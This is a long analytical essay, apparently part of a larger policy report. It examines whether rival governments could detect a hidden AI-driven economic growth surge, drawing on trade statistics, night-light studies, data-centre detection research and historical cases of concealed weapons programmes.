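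Secrecy has drawbacks for the government that imposes it. Russia resumed publishing trade statistics in March 2023, with figures due 40 days after each month, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Resumes Publication of Trade Statistics After Year Long Pause* (2023). The economist Janis Kluge told the paper that more openness would probably help the Kremlin control the economy. A government can also restore a series but remove the sensitive parts. The Insider, an investigative news site, found that about 180 kinds of sanctioned goods, including drilling machines and industrial furnaces, vanished from Russian customs records simultaneously at the end of 2024, while companies that specialised in them kept trading. Russia still imported more than $5.7 billion of sanctioned goods in the first three months of 2025.

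Trade statistics on chips, gas turbines, transformers, copper and robots are useful for tracking an AI surge. The international code that customs services use to classify goods has separate entries for large gas turbines, large transformers, refined copper and industrial robots. Chips are harder to follow because an AI processor can share an entry with much cheaper ones or cross the border inside a server. A rise in their average price per kilogram may be a better clue than the number of shipments. The United States normally publishes monthly trade figures about five weeks after the month ends, then revises them the following month and again each year.

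Mirror data would reveal most about a country that buys its equipment abroad. The United States imports its most advanced chips, largely from Taiwan, so Taiwanese export records would still show these shipments if Washington stopped publishing its own trade data. China makes many of its own transformers and robots, which don't appear in other countries' trade records. If automated factories started making their own parts, imports might fall even as the surge sped up, although purchases of ore and copper could keep rising.

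### Prices and company accounts

Prices are the fastest statistics. Copper, for example, trades every working day, and its past prices are not revised. However, prices don't show who is buying or why. In the second quarter of 2026, electricity prices would have led an analyst looking for the AI boom to the wrong places. According to the IEA, average wholesale prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year earlier because war in the Middle East had disrupted gas shipments. Prices stayed broadly stable in the United States, the country whose data centres use the most power.

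Share prices can show which companies investors expect to benefit from AI. The IEA found that AI had not raised share prices across the energy sector as a whole, but that the valuations of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment had become more closely linked to AI. These valuations are evidence of expectations rather than capacity, and investors may be wrong about future demand.

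Company accounts come out later, but they cover plans as well as past spending. Large American companies normally publish quarterly accounts within about six weeks, and later corrections rarely change the main totals much. The five largest technology spenders now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and those turbines will take years to arrive, so a rival can get earlier warning from order books than from electricity use. Private and state-owned companies may publish much less, and a company's worldwide spending doesn't show how much it is building in any one country.

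China publishes totals for its larger industrial companies about four weeks after each reporting period. The National Bureau of Statistics' *The Profits of Industrial Enterprises above Designated Size* reports profits of 5.95 trillion yuan for the first ten months of 2025, up 1.9% on a "comparable basis". The group of companies changes from year to year, so an outsider who divides one year's published total by the previous year's can get a different growth rate.

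### Night lights as a check on reported growth

China reported that its economy grew by 5.0% in 2025, a figure that the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026) still called preliminary on 28 February. Electricity use also rose by 5%, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). The match is mildly reassuring, but both figures come from the same government, so an independent check needs data from another source.

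*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) compares light at night with official output (GDP) for 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. American military weather satellites record almost every inhabited place each evening, and scientists average the images into yearly maps that grade the brightness of each patch of less than a square kilometre from 0 to 63. The economists measured changes within each country so that lasting national habits would not distort the result. They also removed effects common to all countries in a given year, such as those caused by a new satellite.

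A 10% rise in night-time light was associated with a rise of about 2.8% in measured GDP (an elasticity of 0.277). Over the longer period from 1992–93 to 2005–06, the elasticity was 0.32. Electricity use predicted GDP about as well, with an elasticity of 0.283, but data were available for only 128 of the countries.

An elasticity of about 0.3 does not mean that light grows three times as fast as the economy. For low- and middle-income countries, Henderson and colleagues estimate that light grows by about 1.15% for each 1% of true growth. But light also varies for reasons unrelated to output, and this noise lowers the amount of growth that an analyst should infer from it:

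growth to infer per 1% more light = (1 ÷ 1.15) × share of the variation in light that comes from true growth

Their estimates imply a share of about 36%, which gives roughly 0.31.

Night-time light is therefore most useful for correcting poor statistics. For the 30 countries with the weakest statistical offices, Henderson and colleagues give official growth and the light-based estimate nearly equal weight. Myanmar reported growth of 10.0% a year, the light-based estimate was 3.3%, and the combined estimate is 6.5%. For countries with better statistics, they give the official figure about 85% of the weight.

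Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the same kind of night-time light data to look for exaggerated GDP growth. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the paper compared 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using Freedom House scores to separate democracies from autocracies. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported higher GDP growth. Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so, which makes deception a more plausible explanation than differences in lighting. The 35% figure is less certain, because the link between light and output varies from country to country.

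Luis Martinez said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, that autocracies avoid inflating figures others can check, such as trade. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption.

A government hiding a surge would have to understate growth, and by far more than 35%. If its economy grew by 30% a year while it reported 5%, true output after three years would be nearly twice the official figure. It would have to falsify its electricity and industrial figures to match, and its trading partners' records could still reveal the surge. Hiding the surge would be much easier early on, while the new sector is small.

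### How AI could weaken the old measures

Electricity use is a poor guide to how much work AI does. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI's electricity use rises by 50% while each task needs a tenth of the energy, the number of tasks rises fifteenfold. But users are also moving to tasks that need more energy. Generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A rival that knew only the electricity figure could not tell whether AI labour had grown by half or many times over.

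AI can also raise output elsewhere in the economy without a matching rise in energy use. The IEA expects much of the gain to come in rich countries' knowledge-intensive services, which use relatively little energy per dollar of output. It estimates that growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%. That estimate is based on task-by-task productivity gains and does not cover a surge in which robots build more factories.

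Some of the power may not pass through the public grid. By 2030, gas plants built beside data centres may supply 15 to 27 GW, mostly in the United States. Where official figures cover only the grid, fuel sales and turbine orders would be better evidence of this supply.

Night lights may lose the most accuracy as a measure of growth. Henderson and colleagues point out that extra steel production adds more visible light than extra software of the same value. The satellites they used also could not detect any increase in places already at the top of the brightness scale. Fully automated factories could work in the dark, with no commuters, street lamps or shops around them.

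An industrial explosion would partly restore the link between output and physical inputs, because even the best-designed furnaces and robots need electricity and metal. Electricity, trade and output statistics would therefore become more useful once factories were multiplying.

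## What visible growth does not show

A rival that has found a new data centre or factory still has to work out what the site is for and how much it adds to the other country's power. Images, electricity figures and trade records are much weaker evidence of either than of the site's existence.

As at Ulanqab, who uses Google's data centre in Omaha is a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the site at 237 MW of IT power and $9.0 billion, and lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a "speculative" user. Knowing the user would not show what the site is used for because, as Epoch AI points out, AI companies may use the same data centres to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers.

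### How large a hidden data centre could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews ways to find computing capacity that a country has not declared. It concludes that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) if nobody is trying to hide them. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs heavy cooling equipment, which is unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Below 10 MW, data centres use much the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and detection gets much harder.

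The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish the limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

Electricity records narrow the search for data centres but cannot confirm which sites are data centres, because cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, with a range of 335 to 1,325, so even the number of ordinary data centres is uncertain.

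If a government tried to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 would draw about 130 MW and have roughly a fifteenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists images, suppliers' documents and inspections among the ways to find hidden sites, but a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find this way.

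Counting chips is a separate way to check for hidden clusters. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most, and probably fewer, since many of the untraced chips presumably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

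The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, has considered a case in which the United States and China agree to limit AI and China starts diverting chips a year beforehand. The group estimates that, if both governments act competently, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of the group's *Additional research for Plan A*. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, write that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

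None of these estimates suggests that a country could hide a growth surge. AI systems that did a large share of a nation's work would need power plants, factories, and far more computing power than a hidden cluster could supply. A small hidden cluster might still be enough for important research, especially if better algorithms reduced the computing power that research needed.

### Telling military from civilian use

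Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two properties of a technology.

They call one of these distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It is high if the military version looks different, needs its own development and production process, or operates in different places. It is also high if converting the civilian version takes a long time, because rivals have longer to notice. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

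The other property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It determines how much inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to look for armed drones also learns how many military drones the country could make in a war, and perhaps some trade secrets. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns very little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

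Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves, and found four patterns:

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to an agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements possible if inspectors see only limited areas |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

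They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". A state in this zone needs close inspections to catch cheating, but its rival cannot safely allow them. They base the classification on their own case studies and deliberately set aside politics and the balance of power, so it explains why some agreements are harder to design but doesn't explain why governments want them.

Vaynman and Volpe apply the argument to artificial general intelligence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They put AI in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries or coordinate a swarm of drones, and an inspector might need access to its algorithms and training data to check which it does. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial AI breakthroughs to stay fairly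 public, but warn that a state could use this commercial activity as cover for military work.

China's armed forces already draw on the civilian supply of AI. *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the armed forces seek advanced American-designed chips and use Chinese large language models. A rival that counted chips or watched Chinese AI companies would therefore see part of a military programme but be unable to distinguish it from civilian activity.

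AI could also blur distinctions between military and civilian equipment that are clear today. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, for instance, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missiles could pass for an ordinary freighter. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time for some conversions to military use from months to hours, because the military would mainly have to retrain software.

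Their remedy is an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies agree to keep military AI recognisably different, for example by running it on separate hardware. They cite a Cold War precedent. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets were at first deployed in similar ways. By the 1970s both countries had put their missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. This unintentionally made the two easier to tell apart.

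A cartel would be harder to form during a growth surge. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers reach AI milestones at about the same time. A surge in one country would break that assumption, and that country's government might see little reason to accept shared rules.

A surge would also involve almost every industry, so an inspector checking its purpose would have to see most of the economy. Even if military AI ran on separate hardware, inspectors could not tell from this whether a steelworks or robot factory would supply an army. Rivals could learn more from shipyards, missile fields and military bases, where finished weapons appear. Their warning time would depend on how quickly factories could switch to making weapons.

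### More capability from the same buildings

A country's AI can become much more capable without any new construction. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, an unchanged data centre can do eight times as much after three years. A surprise discovery could have the same effect in weeks. In either case, the data centre's cooling towers, substations and power consumption could look the same as before.

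New chips can also make a site's computing capacity grow much faster than its power. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's IT power to rise by two thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 MW to 395 MW, while its computing capacity rises about 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that putting national computing resources under one organisation would probably bring the growth in AI training forward by about a year. Most of the reorganisation would be in contracts and networks.

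These hidden gains make it harder to date a growth surge. If the industrial explosion follows the intelligence explosion, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the leader could use the time between them to test designs in simulation, plan supply chains and work out what to build first. A rival that dated the surge from the first unusual construction site would then underestimate how far behind it was. It could build a factory of the same size and still lack the software and robot designs that made the leader's factory productive.

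The leader would still have to build in the open to turn its AI lead into industrial output, but it can make and use cyber weapons with hardware it already has.

### Four objections to relying on observation

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions whether rivals can follow each other's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance, so each side has to know when the other is close to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that rivals can know this, and some apply more strongly than others to a growth surge.

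He argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to AI progress, because better algorithms or training data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025 because it had cost much less to develop than leading American models. This objection is strong against attempts to predict a surge, but weaker once physical growth begins, because new factories and extra electricity are part of the growth itself. They are still little help in predicting how fast the next doubling will come.

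Rivals may also have too little time to respond. Arnold cites Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" within minutes, hours or days, which would leave no time to gather intelligence, let alone act on it. A surge would be slower at first, since in even Davidson and Hadshar's optimistic estimate, the stock of robots takes about a year to double. The objection would apply if doubling times fell to weeks.

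Arnold also expects AI development to be spread over more laboratories and sites than intelligence services can watch. In a growth surge, dispersal would hinder detection less, because analysts could miss hundreds of factories and still see the overall growth in power and trade figures. But dispersal would make the factories' purpose harder to judge, since the few that made weapons could be anywhere among thousands that didn't.

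Finally, espionage can cause a crisis. Spies sent to measure a country's progress can also steal its technology, and that country cannot easily tell which they are doing. Watching a surge by satellite or through trade records carries much less of this risk. But satellite images do not show a government's plans, so a rival that wanted to know the purpose of the growth would still need human sources and hacking.

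### Missed surges and false alarms

Arnold describes how each kind of mistake might happen. The United States could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American agencies could overlook a powerful new model design and respond too late. With a growth surge, a rival is more likely to misread what it sees than to see nothing. It might watch all the construction and still dismiss it as another investment boom. The leader's government might not recognize the surge either, because a commercial boom could turn into one without anyone planning a bid for dominance.

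Observers already infer intent from construction. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes China's buildout as part of a "state-directed campaign to dominate global artificial intelligence". Strider sells intelligence on foreign competitors and SCSP campaigns for stronger American technology policy, so both have reasons to stress the threat. They may be right, and they draw on Chinese policy as well as construction. But an analyst in Beijing could read the American companies' planned $720 billion of capital spending in much the same way, even though those companies serve customers and answer to shareholders.

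A simple calculation shows why construction is weak evidence of a bid for dominance. Let p be the probability a government gives to such a bid before it sees a new sign. Let a be the chance of seeing that sign if there is a bid, and b the chance of seeing it in an ordinary boom. Then:

new probability = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose p is 5%, and large building sites appear in 95% of bids and 80% of ordinary booms. Seeing them raises the probability only to about 6%. Now suppose the leader suddenly bans exports of its robots and AI, which happens in 60% of bids but only 5% of ordinary booms. Starting from 5% again, seeing the ban raises the probability to about 39%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the numbers, a rival learns most from signs that an ordinary boom would rarely produce.

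Better evidence doesn't help if a government interprets everything as a threat. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission Congress set up to study relations with China, said he assumed that China's best AI was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume this (Washington Times, 2025). If the US government judged evidence by this rule, no amount of visible restraint could reassure it, though the assumption may be sensible caution for a defence planner.

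The decision also depends on which mistake a government fears more. If it has to choose between stopping the growth by force and doing nothing, it should use force only when the probability of a real bid exceeds:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed bid)

If missing a bid would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless boom, the threshold is 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and a government that initially put the chance of a bid at 5% would attack before it saw any building sites. Real governments have milder options, but exaggerated fears of what AI will do can still outweigh good intelligence.

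Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues consider how such fears might grow. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. A visible surge would remove some doubt about abilities but little about intentions. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, right or wrong. He advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival is nervous. He also doubts that the US government could do much to calm expectations, because AI companies seeking investment have strong reasons to raise them.

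## How past buildups were hidden in civilian economies

Governments have misread other countries' factories for at least a century, and archives and defectors have since revealed what those governments saw and missed. The best-documented cases are weapons programmes that a government hid inside civilian industry or behind a false budget. All were much smaller than a growth surge would be, so they are more useful for understanding how rivals interpret evidence than for estimating how much evidence a surge would leave.

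### German rearmament before 1935

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, tanks and submarines. German companies kept up their skills abroad. Krupp developed guns with the Swedish firm Bofors, a group of shipyards opened a submarine design office in The Hague, and Junkers built aircraft near Moscow. According to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*, German firms also built military aircraft disguised as civilian or sports planes, while the government subsidised civil aviation.

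Germany used the Soviet Union for military work that was too conspicuous to do at home. After the two countries signed the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922, the Soviets hosted hundreds of German soldiers, engineers and scientists at secret bases. Roughly 120 German fighter pilots trained at one of them, Lipetsk, between 1925 and 1933. According to HistoryNet, crews flew aircraft across the border at night, and military goods travelled by roundabout routes in boxes marked "farm machinery". The historian Ian Johnson, who worked in 23 archives, argues in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* that Germany could not have started a war without this work. Because Lipetsk trained so few pilots, the main value of the work was presumably in tested designs and experienced instructors.

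In December 1926, after four years of secrecy, the *Manchester Guardian* and the German Social Democrats exposed some of the cooperation, and the German government fell. Outsiders heard about the work but did little. The Allies wanted better relations with Berlin, and that same month they agreed to withdraw their arms inspectors from Germany. Feldgrau's *German Military in the Soviet Union 1918-1933*, a page on a military history website, is therefore not quite accurate in describing the work as largely undetected until 1933.

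After Hitler came to power in 1933, the government also had to hide its military spending. Four large companies set up a shell firm, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Mefo), with a capital of one million Reichsmarks. Arms suppliers took payment in Mefo bills, which were promises to pay later that they could exchange for cash at the central bank. The bills nominally ran for three months but could stay in circulation for up to five years. This let the government buy weapons without entering the cost in its budget. By 1938 about 12 billion Reichsmarks of these bills were outstanding. But the bills did not hide all of the spending. The budget that Germany published in March 1934 showed a steep rise in military spending, and France cited it the following month when it refused to legalise German rearmament.

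Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre, a small office that Desmond Morton had run since 1931, studied economic evidence. By 1934 it was reporting on the growth of the German aircraft industry. But the army, navy and air ministries each studied their own German counterpart, and nobody combined the findings. The Air Staff assumed that Germany wanted a well-trained force and would therefore expand no faster than the Royal Air Force thought sensible. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, told Parliament that Britain would still have a lead of nearly 50% in the air a year later. In May 1935 he admitted that his forecast had been completely wrong.

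By then Germany had stopped hiding its air force. It acknowledged the Luftwaffe on 26 February 1935, according to museum-digital, and in March Hitler told British ministers that the Luftwaffe had already caught up with the RAF. He was bluffing, since many of its aircraft were trainers or converted transports. Earlier secret work helped Germany commission its first new submarine on 29 June 1935, eleven days after an agreement with Britain allowed it to have any.

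In *The Ultimate Enemy*, the historian Wesley Wark finds that British intelligence agencies first badly underestimated German rearmament and then wildly overestimated it, and that Neville Chamberlain and other leaders used intelligence to support what they already believed. *The German Air Force*, an article written after the Munich Agreement of 1938, says that claims of German superiority in the air had influenced opinion during the crisis, and that Germany treated sending information about its air force abroad as high treason. Yet in September 1938 the Luftwaffe's own planners had concluded that they could not defeat Britain from the air.

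The Industrial Intelligence Centre made a different error in 1939, when it believed that German industry was already close to its limit. German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944, partly with labour and materials from occupied countries.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. The army built a town for 75,000 people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, along with several enormous plants, one of them half a mile long. The site's peak demand was about 300 MW, or roughly 1% of American electricity generation, which is about the same share as data services have in China's current statistics. Trains and lorries brought in huge amounts of material, but almost nothing seemed to come out, because couriers carried the enriched uranium away in briefcases.

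Local people could see the construction, but most of them and most of the workers did not know its purpose. In 1943 the Secretary of War persuaded Senator Harry Truman, whose committee examined war spending, not to investigate the plants. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a forbidden city in New Mexico, the laboratory at Los Alamos, but its reporter could only pass on rumours about what the scientists were making.

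Germany learned very little of this, largely because it could not photograph Tennessee and had few competent agents in the United States. Its physicists had also concluded by 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. On 6 August 1945, British officers told ten captured German scientists about Hiroshima and secretly recorded their conversation. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German uranium project, at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium.

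The Soviet Union knew far more, and it did not depend on seeing the plants. In 1941, before the Manhattan Project formally began, a British official gave it reports on whether a bomb was feasible. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Later the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos, and a Soviet agent, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge.

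Even so, Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief, suspected that some of the reports were a deliberate deception. The Soviet government made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima, almost four years after learning of the Western effort. War with Germany and a shortage of uranium were also good reasons for the delay, so suspicion was probably a smaller cause.

The Americans in turn underestimated the Soviet pace. Shortly before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for it was mid-1953.

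### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing germ weapons. Soon afterwards its government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. It did make some of these, but many of its roughly 30,000 employees, who worked at dozens of sites, developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons for the armed forces.

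Germ weapons programs could be hidden in civilian industry because both used nearly the same equipment. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so military use is hard to tell apart from civilian use. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year, but it was to do so only if war seemed near, so there was no large stockpile to find in peacetime.

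American analysts noticed suspicious Soviet factories on satellite images in the mid-1970s, and a newspaper reported their concern in 1975. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but several prominent American scientists thought the meat explanation plausible, and it was not disproved for more than a decade. When researchers could finally study the outbreak in Russia, they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

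Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organisation. By then, Western governments had been watching some of its buildings for about fifteen years. Even after he told them what to look for, British and American inspectors who visited four sites in January 1991 met evasion and found rooms locked or freshly cleaned. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

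### The CIA's estimates of Soviet defence spending

The Soviet Union published a defence budget of about 17 billion rubles a year in the 1970s, which no Western analyst believed. The CIA therefore built its own estimate from the things it could count. In simplified form, the calculation for weapons was:

cost in rubles = number of weapons × what each would cost in the United States × rubles per dollar

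Satellites made the CIA's counts of Soviet weapons fairly reliable. The cost of those weapons in rubles was much harder to find, because Soviet planners set prices and kept those of weapons secret. The CIA assumed that Soviet arms factories were much more efficient than the rest of Soviet industry, so it converted its dollar estimates into too few rubles.

The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put military and space spending that year at 20.4 billion rubles. A decade later, the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* gave 35 to 40 billion for the same year. The later figure is in 1970 prices, but the difference in prices would not explain most of the gap. The change came in 1976, when new evidence on Soviet prices led the CIA to raise its estimate of defence spending from 6–8% of Soviet output to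 11–13%.

The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* mentions a much-discussed paradox that had been a clue that the old estimate of the Soviet defence burden was too low. The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and supported military programmes at least as large, yet defence seemed to take roughly the same share of output in both countries. If a dollar's worth of weapons had imposed the same burden in each economy, the Soviet share would have been at least twice the American one. The old estimate made sense only if Soviet arms factories were unusually efficient.

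The CIA said that most of the increase came from higher prices, not from finding twice as many tanks. This meant that the Soviet economy was paying about twice as much as analysts had thought for much the same forces, which was a sign of weakness. Many people still took the higher figure as proof of a greater threat. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press article from the Carter years, questioned whether prices explained the whole increase. The CIA had also doubled the share of the total that went to buying weapons, returning it to the 1960 level of 40%. Together, the two changes quadrupled the estimate of weapons spending, which the article took to mean that the agency now assumed more or better weapons.

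American agencies also misdated the slowdown in Soviet military spending growth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, they decided in 1986 that it had begun twelve years earlier, in 1974, not 1976 as they had believed.

### A secret chip-making machine in Shenzhen

A more recent case involves the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips. They cost around $250 million each, and their only maker, ASML of the Netherlands, has never sold one to a Chinese customer. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype. Two people with knowledge of the project said that it filled nearly an entire factory floor, had been complete since early 2025 and was producing EUV light but no working chips.

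The secrecy mostly concerned people and purchases. Former ASML engineers worked under false names, with matching identity cards. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the work, kept its teams apart, so few employees knew what other teams were doing. Buyers salvaged parts from older ASML machines and sometimes used chains of intermediaries to hide who the parts were for.

Other traces were public. Reuters found government documents offering foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan from 2019, and eight patents on EUV light sources that one research team had filed within 18 months. A state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. An outsider could tell from these that China was trying to build the machine, but not how far it had got. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already running, ASML's chief executive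 said China would need "many, many years".

Public evidence since then is stronger for the effort's existence than for its success. In September 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said that China was developing EUV equipment but still relied on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. He gave no timetable, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*. As far as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* could establish in 2026, the prototype has still not exposed a wafer. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. For *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed Korean specialists who doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade.

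Analysts also disagree about what exists in Shenzhen. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* argues that China has only a light source, about 20 times weaker than Western ones, and that the media were wrong to call it a tool. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) likewise treats the light source as a difficult first step. Reuters' sources described a more complete system, in which the light fed into optics that still needed much refinement. Outsiders cannot settle this without access to the laboratory.

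Boasting makes the evidence harder to interpret. Claims that Huawei would start trial production with EUV in 2025 spread through Chinese media, but nobody traced them to a primary source. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source at a Shanghai fair without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the specifications are therefore only the company's claims. Ahn Jin-ho, one of Jo's experts, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. A country can gain from appearing further ahead than it is, and Hitler's claim to have caught up with the RAF had a similar use.

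A less glamorous project stayed out of the news for longer. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun to produce DUV chipmaking machines. It had been in the corporate register since August 2023, with a capital of 7 billion yuan but no website. Potkin identified it almost three years later, in July 2026, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. Aishengna planned to make about five machines that year, while ASML delivers about 130 comparable ones a year. Investors were still alarmed, and ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days, according to Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (2026).

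### Which mistakes recur

The time that outsiders needed varied enormously, and it depended less on the size of the buildings than on whether an insider talked.

| Programme | Observer | Time to a fairly clear picture | What provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German work in the Soviet Union | Allies | 4 years, in part | Newspaper and politicians |
| Manhattan Project | Soviet Union | Almost none | Spies |
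| Manhattan Project | Germany | 3 years | Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat | Britain and United States | About 15 years | Defector |
| Soviet defence burden | United States | At least 9 years | New evidence on prices |
| Chinese EUV prototype | Public | About 6 years | Anonymous insiders |

The last row counts from the start of the recruitment drive in 2019, and intelligence agencies may have known earlier than Reuters' readers. The table also cannot include programmes that nobody discovered, so the true average could be longer.

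Observers seldom had trouble finding large plants. The United States used satellites to photograph Biopreparat's sites and count Soviet missiles, and the Industrial Intelligence Centre tracked German aircraft factories. Observers more often misjudged a plant's purpose, as with Biopreparat, or the quality of the forces being built, as with an air force full of trainer aircraft. They also repeatedly misjudged the pace of buildups, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it.

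Disbelief delayed action in only some of these cases. It did the most harm in the Sverdlovsk case, where a plausible cover story and a shortage of evidence reinforced each other. Germany remained unaware of Oak Ridge mainly because it lacked agents and photographs. The CIA used a wrong conversion rate that fitted a wrong assumption about Soviet industry. In 1926 the Allies may well have believed the newspaper but preferred good relations. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government doubts the evidence or accepts it and has decided to wait.

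### When the growth is itself the source of power

The hidden programmes were tiny parts of their economies. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, less than 1% of what the United States produced in 1944. Biopreparat employed about 0.02% of Soviet workers. The exception was German rearmament, which grew much larger and did not stay hidden. Military spending rose from around 1% of national income in 1933 to nearly 10% in 1935, when Hitler stopped hiding the buildup. He had political reasons for announcing his air force, but a buildup of that size had also become very hard to hide.

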